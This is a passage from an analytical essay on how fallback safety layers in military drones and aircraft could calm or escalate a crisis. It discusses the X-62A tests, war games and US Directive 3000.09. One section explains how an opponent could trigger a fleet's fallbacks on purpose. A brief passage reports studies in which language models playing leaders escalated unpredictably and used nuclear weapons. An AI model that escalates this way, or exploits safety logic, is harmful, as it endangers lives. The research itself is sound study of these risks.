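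The underlying cause is that the two sides are set to keep incompatible distances. Without the hysteresis, A would chatter at around 100 metres while B still pushed it back. If B observed from 120 metres, the cycle would never start. A could also end the cycle by retreating only a limited number of times, then holding its position and alerting an operator, provided that holding position is safe with B at 80 metres.

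### Provoking a fallback deliberately

In the cycle, B displaced A's drone by accident. An opponent who understood A's switching rule could do the same on purpose, and the drone's mission would fail. The opponent wouldn't have to defeat the safety layer, which would still keep the drone safe as designed.

Identical rules increase the risk of a mass fallback, because what an opponent learns from one drone applies to every other drone with the same software. He may be able to trigger a mass fallback after a single observation.

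For each fallback, the designer should therefore ask what an opponent would gain by triggering it at will. An opponent who can make the drone fly home gains an empty patrol area, but gains much less if the drone only slows down and continues its task. A fallback that looks threatening is the most dangerous, because a third party might be able to use it to provoke each side into reacting to the other.

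### Secrecy, unpredictability and disclosure

Secrecy makes a rule harder to exploit, but the protection weakens over time because an opponent learns something about the cause of every fallback he sees. Even while secrecy works, it makes B more cautious. If B has no information about A's safety layer, B has to plan for the worst by keeping larger distances and reacting more often.

**Unpredictability** makes observation less useful to an opponent. Suppose each of A's drones picks a random retreat distance between 100 and 150 metres. An opponent who approaches to 125 metres will make about half of them retreat, without knowing beforehand which half, but he can still make them all retreat by approaching to 100 metres. If the manoeuvre is random too, the other side will find it harder to recognise as defensive. In the TCAS tests, a clearer manoeuvre helped the other aircraft's system respond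 sooner.

**Disclosure** could give B a limit to plan with. If A announces that a drone in fallback never accelerates towards another vehicle, and B believes it, B can plan for a neighbour that coasts. If B had been planning for an acceleration of 4 m/s², this reduces the gap it needs in the earlier example from 14.5 to 4.5 metres. B's drones would then react less often, which would benefit both sides. B can't inspect A's software, but it can observe whether A's drones behave as announced.

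A designer can combine the three by disclosing the manoeuvre while keeping the exact trigger secret and varying it within safe limits. If the designer announced that the drones always retreat, an opponent would learn that pushing works. For drones that can hover, the designer might instead announce that they will stop and hold their position, which gives up no ground. The weak point of this argument is that an opponent might not believe the announcement in a crisis.

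### A safety layer tested on a fighter jet

The best flight record of a barrier-function safety layer comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. To their knowledge, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

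Their system, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with that of a backup controller, which flies a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The system simulates the backup manoeuvre to find the aircraft's remaining margin h, and sets λ = e^(−βh) as long as h is positive. The constant β determines how late the system intervenes. λ rises from near zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, to one at the limit, where the backup controller flies.

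The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another he repeatedly tried to bank through a geofence, a boundary the aircraft was not supposed to cross, and Guardrails kept the aircraft from crossing it.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This happened because the system capped only the commanded g-force, and the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Even if the 14 test points were repeats of a single test, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence.

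In the altitude test, the aircraft also bobbed gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. The backup controller pushed back as the margin shrank, λ fell as the margin recovered, and the pilot's command took the aircraft down again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by taking more control from the pilot, but they thought it more important to leave him enough authority. This is flight evidence that a safety layer and an uncooperative controller can produce a feedback cycle. It applies to opposing drones only by analogy, because both controllers were flying the same aircraft.

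The X-62A was the only aircraft in the safety tests. The floor, ceiling and geofence did not change in response to how it flew, and Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work.

### The X-62A dogfights

In a separate programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart.

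The X-62A had its own safety layer. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That doesn't show how often the automatic trips disengaged it, which would be more useful for studying fallbacks. According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials kept the win-loss record secret.

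It is unclear whether the opposing F-16s had active safety layers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* calls them "stock F-16s" and mentions that the F-16 has a collision avoidance system that can take over from the pilot, but does not say whether it was on during these flights. Even if it was, each opposing aircraft normally had a human flying it, who was part of the same test programme and presumably had no reason to provoke the X-62A's safety trips.

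Other flights leave the same gap. In December 2022, AI agents in the X-62A fought simulated AI opponents, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. The target was a T-38 jet trainer, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which does not mention a safety layer on the T-38. A parallel programme that month tested new rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

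DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot on board who can take control by flipping a switch. The programme has not yet reached its planned tests with several aircraft.

### Experiments with a safety layer on both sides

A brief search found no published experiment that tests two separately designed runtime assurance systems against each other. Classified tests may exist, and some public ones may be poorly documented. For example, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI systems as routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range. That description does not specify whether AI flies both aircraft or what safety layers they carry.

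The closest published work found is the simulation by Acharya and colleagues, in which every robot on both teams has its own barrier filter, so filtered opponents do meet. But both teams use the same control architecture from the same designers, and the experiment was designed to test whether language models can assign sensible roles, not to measure how one side's filter affects the other's.

The two sides also know more about each other than real opponents would. An attacker ordered to evade reacts to the plans the defenders have just computed. The simulation has perfect detection within each robot's field of view, no communication delay, and a flat field without wind or other disturbances. Acharya and colleagues do not claim that it represents real deployments. The simulation could not have revealed swings like those in the delay example, where both sides act on measurements a second old.

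## Judging whether fallbacks make a flash war more or less likely

Suppose two navies face each other in a crisis, and forty patrol drones on one side lose satellite positioning and turn for home. The other navy might relax, or it might see an undefended coast or suspect a trick. Without a published test of two opposing safety layers, anyone judging the risk has to rely on arguments, war games, a few incidents and a comparison with stock markets.

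### The argument and its premises

Paul Scharre set out the core of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published in 2016 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He compares autonomous weapons with the trading algorithms involved in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also argues that identical weapons are especially dangerous because a whole fleet could make the same mistake at once. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so, since they may reach different conclusions in the same situation.

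Altmann and Sauer apply the comparison to crises between states in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagine two swarms close together when both sides think war could break out. The software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, so a glint of sunlight, a sudden move or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire. Scharre called such a conflict a "flash war" in *Foreign Policy* (2018).

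The argument assumes that both sides' systems react to each other faster than people can follow, that neither side can tell why the other's systems acted, and that the systems have the authority to do serious harm.

Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example of the interaction. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The loop gain was evidently above one, but the price took weeks to rise, one seller stepped in, and nobody bought the book. A flash war would need a similar loop to run in seconds, between systems that can do damage before anyone steps in. It would also need automation on both sides, and Altmann and Sauer don't expect the same escalation against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

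On opacity, Leys (2018) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that a side can't be certain when even its own weapons might fire first. He doubts that experience will reduce this uncertainty, because both sides keep replacing their systems and lessons from the old ones may not apply to the new. This is less of a problem for baseline controllers, which designers keep simple and can leave unchanged for years.

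The most disputed premise is that militaries will delegate authority to machines. The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026, and according to the new text, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" (Bloomberg News, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a flash war might not need full delegation. In a fictional history by three US officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story isn't evidence, but people who act quickly on automated warnings could plausibly escalate a conflict as a machine could.

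A fallback satisfies most of these premises almost by definition, since it is a fast, automatic reaction that outsiders can't easily explain. The designer has the most control over authority, because the designer decides what the baseline controller may do.

### Four paths from a fallback to escalation

| Path | What the baseline controller would have to do | What the other side would have to believe |
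|---|---|---|
| A mass manoeuvre looks like preparation for an attack | Move many units at once in a way that attackers also move | The move is deliberate |
| A mass withdrawal invites an attack | Remove units that were guarding something | The gap is real and will last long enough to use |
| A commander fears losing his forces and acts early | Leave units exposed or unable to defend themselves | They are an easy target, or at least the commander must fear that it believes so |
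| The fallback permits defensive fire | Shoot at approaching vehicles without asking an operator | The shot was an ordered attack, unless its own systems return fire automatically |

**A manoeuvre that looks like an attack** is most alarming when the other side has rarely seen it happen for harmless reasons. Suppose side B thinks there is a 1% chance that side A is about to attack. A's drones suddenly close into a tight formation, which they would do before 90% of attacks. If fallbacks and exercises also produce the formation in 10% of periods when no attack is coming, B's estimate should rise to about 8%. If they produce it in only 0.1% of those periods, the estimate should rise to about 90%.

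This is a problem because engineers try to make fallbacks rare. The designer can avoid it by choosing a manoeuvre that doesn't suggest an attack. If A's drones were no more likely to land together before an attack than at any other time, a mass landing would leave B's estimate at 1%.

In real incidents, people have mistaken errors for intent. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, according to an article on The Forge, an Australian defence site. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot had to treat a radar lock as a threat even though it came from a US Patriot air defence battery. He fired on the radar and destroyed it but killed nobody, CNAS reports.

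A withdrawal creates an opportunity only if the other side can reach the gap before it closes. If the drones will be back in 20 minutes and the nearest attacking boats are an hour away, the boats can't use the gap. But an opponent who caused the withdrawal by jamming could have moved the boats closer beforehand. The designer should therefore compare the length of the gap with the time a prepared opponent needs to reach it.

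**Fear of losing forces** depends on how much there is to lose. Suppose a commander rates the cost of a war at 100 and the extra cost of losing his forces in a surprise attack at L. If he fires first, he saves his forces but certainly gets the war. If he waits, he suffers both costs with probability p, his estimate that an attack is coming. Firing first then looks cheaper when

p > 100 / (100 + L)

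He fires first once he is more than 80% sure if L is 25, or more than 95% sure if L is 5. A commander who is 90% sure, like side B in the formation example, would fire to save the more valuable force but wait if he only had cheap drones to lose. The baseline controller can also change L, because drones that scatter and land under cover are harder to destroy than drones that hover in a cluster. The calculation leaves out the choice to spend a few more minutes finding out what has happened, which may be the best option if the commander has the time.

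**Defensive fire** is the path that most resembles a flash war. Navies already use automatic defensive fire, and Leys describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that crews can set to engage incoming missiles by itself because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. Suppose the baseline controllers on side A's drones may likewise shoot at anything that comes within 500 metres after the radio link fails. If side B sends a drone to see why A's drones have stopped answering, one of them will shoot at it. If B's drones may also return fire automatically, the exchange can grow without anyone on either side judging what is happening. The other three paths will often involve a person's judgement, which gives both sides more chance to notice the mistake.

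### Why a fallback might calm a crisis

A unit that hovers, lands or ceases fire stops responding to the other side's moves. If all of A's drones do this, A's gain falls close to zero and the loop should stop after B's next response. An opponent who had already decided to attack would carry on, but that would be a deliberate war rather than a flash war.

Distance also slows events. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses 1 kilometre in about three seconds but needs more than five minutes for 100 kilometres. Altmann and Sauer recognise that people had a chance to check false alarms during the Cold War because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a first strike with only five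 missiles made no sense. The flash-war argument is therefore much weaker for forces far apart than for those at close range.

Even if two drone fleets destroyed each other in a minute, their governments would still have to decide whether to go to war. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. The United States carried out cyber-attacks instead.

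Losses of uncrewed systems may also provoke milder responses. The Forge describes war games and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people retaliated less aggressively for losing a drone than for losing a crewed aircraft in a similar situation. This suggests that L is small for drones, which weakens the fear of losing forces.

The same article argues that leaders are tempted to take more risks when they have less to lose. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and then struck the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. The incident shows that drones can begin a chain of retaliation that soon involves crewed aircraft, although it wasn't a flash war, because people made the main decisions to escalate. Lin-Greenberg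 may be right about how leaders respond to a single loss, even if drones make such incidents more frequent.

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that before a crisis begins, militaries and leaders have little reason to let AI make decisions that could start a war, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open. He expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. His article is mainly about nuclear forces, where the stakes are highest, and a navy might be less careful with a few dozen patrol drones.

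*AI and Autonomy in War*, published by the research organisation CNA in 2018, goes further. It concludes that there is little real risk behind the usual worries about autonomous weapons, because people who hold them misjudge the technology or overlook the larger military process around each weapon. However, CNA described that risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, and a fleet could start a crisis without causing either.

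The main weakness in the argument that fallbacks make a flash war less likely is that the safest fallback in a crisis may be the worst for the side that uses it. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries will give up human checks because slower systems lose battles. For the same reason, a navy might refuse to buy drones that land and cease fire whenever something goes wrong.

### Which fallbacks are calming

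| Fallback | Why it may calm a crisis | What can undo the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | It stops the most dangerous reaction | A poor rule for resuming fire |
| Hover or stop | The units no longer respond to provocation | They stay armed and block the area |
| Land | The units visibly give up the ability to fight | The owner fears losing them on the ground |
| Return to base | The two sides move further apart | The withdrawal opens a gap |
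| Close into formation | It may protect the units from attack | It looks like preparation for one |
| Return fire | It may deter a deliberate attack | One false alarm starts a fight |

A stopped unit can still be dangerous. The Navy drone boats that idled off California mainly endangered nearby vessels. If armed boats stopped responding to commands but kept choosing targets, they would act like a minefield, which CNAS calls "accidental mining". A designer who wants a hover or a stop to calm a crisis should make the unit cease fire as well.

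The rule for resuming fire needs as much scrutiny as the rule for ceasing fire. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automated engagements. This worked as a cease-fire for about a week. Then, on 2 April, a battery's computer falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" so that it could respond, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that it was in automatic firing mode. It fired a missile that hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

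Correlation can be an advantage when the fallback is to cease fire. If all forty drones cease fire in the same second, the other side's systems have no fire to return, but if they stop one at a time over a minute, the last few can keep the exchange going. Staggering withdrawals, however, leaves some drones on guard. A designer could therefore make all the drones cease fire together but stagger their flights home.

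### What the market comparison shows

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the official report, as CNAS summarises it, the fall began when an automated program sold a large position in 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken several hours. The program interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms, and prices dropped rapidly.

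Other researchers and officials have disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation, and a senior regulator said his conduct was at least partly responsible for the crash. Independent research suggests several causes combined. Most analysts agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse, but it isn't a clear case of algorithms alone causing a disaster.

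During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Five seconds is short for a person, but two systems that each respond in a tenth of a second could exchange 50 reactions in that time. The pause may not have caused the recovery, although such a pause does give buyers time to return.

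Exchanges later added circuit breakers, which halt trading in a single share when its price moves too quickly. CNAS reports that a handful are triggered on an average day, but on 24 August 2015 there were more than 1,000 halts across several exchanges. This was the equivalent of a correlated fallback in a fleet, because the halts followed similar rules and large price swings met the condition for many securities at once. A halt that works for one share can add to the confusion when hundreds happen together, because traders find it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

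The comparison is limited because an exchange has authority over both buyers and sellers. It stops them at the same moment, so neither loses by stopping. It can also cancel trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. CNAS and Altmann and Sauer both point out that opposing militaries have no such authority above them. Russia acted somewhat like a referee in 2018, but only after several rounds of strikes.

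The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed similar circuit breakers for military AI systems. Without a referee to halt both sides, each would have to build its own. If only side A has a breaker, it can stop a loop in which side B only reacts to A, but it can't protect A from an opponent who sees the pause as a chance to attack. Militaries may therefore set their breakers to trip too late or leave them off in a crisis.

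### What war games have found

The best-known war game on this question is described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Human players managed a conflict involving both crewed and autonomous systems. They set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

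RAND calls the study exploratory, and its main observations come from a single game, so it shows that players can escalate unintentionally this way but not how often they would. Using autonomy settings as signals is a particular concern with fallbacks, because a fallback changes a unit's behavior without anyone meaning to send a message. If a drone lost its radio link and switched to a more autonomous mode, an opponent might think the drone's commander had chosen to be tougher.

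RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those of de-escalation. A mass hover might calm a human commander, but the other side's software might not recognise it as de-escalation. As with TCAS, an easily recognised manoeuvre would help, such as a steady descent with weapons radars switched off.

In 2023, a series of crisis games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gave less cause for alarm. The games were a randomised trial that varied how much AI a rival great power appeared to use. *Algorithmic Stability*, the CSIS paper on the games, reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and that they still tried to combine several instruments of power. The randomised design makes this stronger evidence than one game, but the trial tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's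 AI. It supports the claim that leaders' habits survive new technology, and is only weak evidence about two drone fleets that react within a second.

Other researchers have let language models play the leaders. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* summarises a test of five off-the-shelf models, which escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In a later study by Kenneth Payne, language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations.

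League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got different results with a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. When the models set their own goals, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

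League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write any move instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference from Payne's result. Their games also concern leaders' decisions, while a baseline controller usually follows fixed rules. If they are right about goals, though, their finding may still apply to these controllers. A controller that must hold a disputed position as well as keep its drone safe would then be more likely to push back against an opponent than one that only has to keep its drone safe.

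### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets guidelines meant to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. It focuses mainly on unintended engagements, defined in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists as force that damages people or objects that human operators "did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure. Several of these can also trigger fallbacks across a fleet at once.

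If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the directive requires it to stop or get further input from an operator. The directive also forbids semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from selecting their own targets when communications fail.

These rules address the defensive-fire path for that class of weapon, but not the other three paths, because a fleet that flies home or closes into formation hasn't used force, however the other side responds. The lost-communications rule also doesn't cover weapons designed to select their own targets. A fleet could therefore satisfy the directive's rules on engagements and still have a fallback that frightens an opponent into shooting.

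The rules may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim of the update, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and the deadline fell on 3 September. A designer should check which version is in force before relying on either rule.

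### Agreements that could interrupt an exchange

States have agreed on some general principles. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the most important decision, but not what patrol drones do when they lose satellite positioning.

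Horowitz also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about systems that use machine learning. The two sides could use it to describe what their drones do when they lose a link, and to warn each other before exercises. In the formation example, this would help B recognise a harmless cause it had never seen.

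Altmann and Sauer consider stronger measures, including a limit on encounters between swarms and a ban on attacking nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. They think states would reject these measures to avoid losing too much military capability, and they prefer a complete ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people. An agreement covering only fallbacks might be easier to accept, since it would not restrict the advanced controllers. A state might still refuse to disclose a fallback that an opponent could exploit.

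Compliance would be hard to check because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, a state could change its software back within minutes of an inspection. They propose sealed recorders that store what each weapon sensed and what its operators ordered. The records could show later that a threatening manoeuvre was only a fallback, which might help two governments stop after a first clash. But as Leys says of similar recorders, a report written after a conflict has begun is of limited use.

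A hotline works sooner, if the other side believes the caller. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. CNAS doubts it would have helped in 1983, because the Americans would have denied launching missiles whether or not they had. A message about a fallback is easier to confirm. If A calls to say its drones have lost satellite positioning and are landing, B can watch them land.

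The call still takes minutes, so a hotline also requires an agreed minimum distance between the fleets. At 1 kilometre, the missile in the earlier example arrives before anyone can call. At 50 kilometres, it takes nearly three minutes, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second takes almost half an hour. B then has little time to ask about a missile, but enough to find out why forty drones have suddenly changed course.
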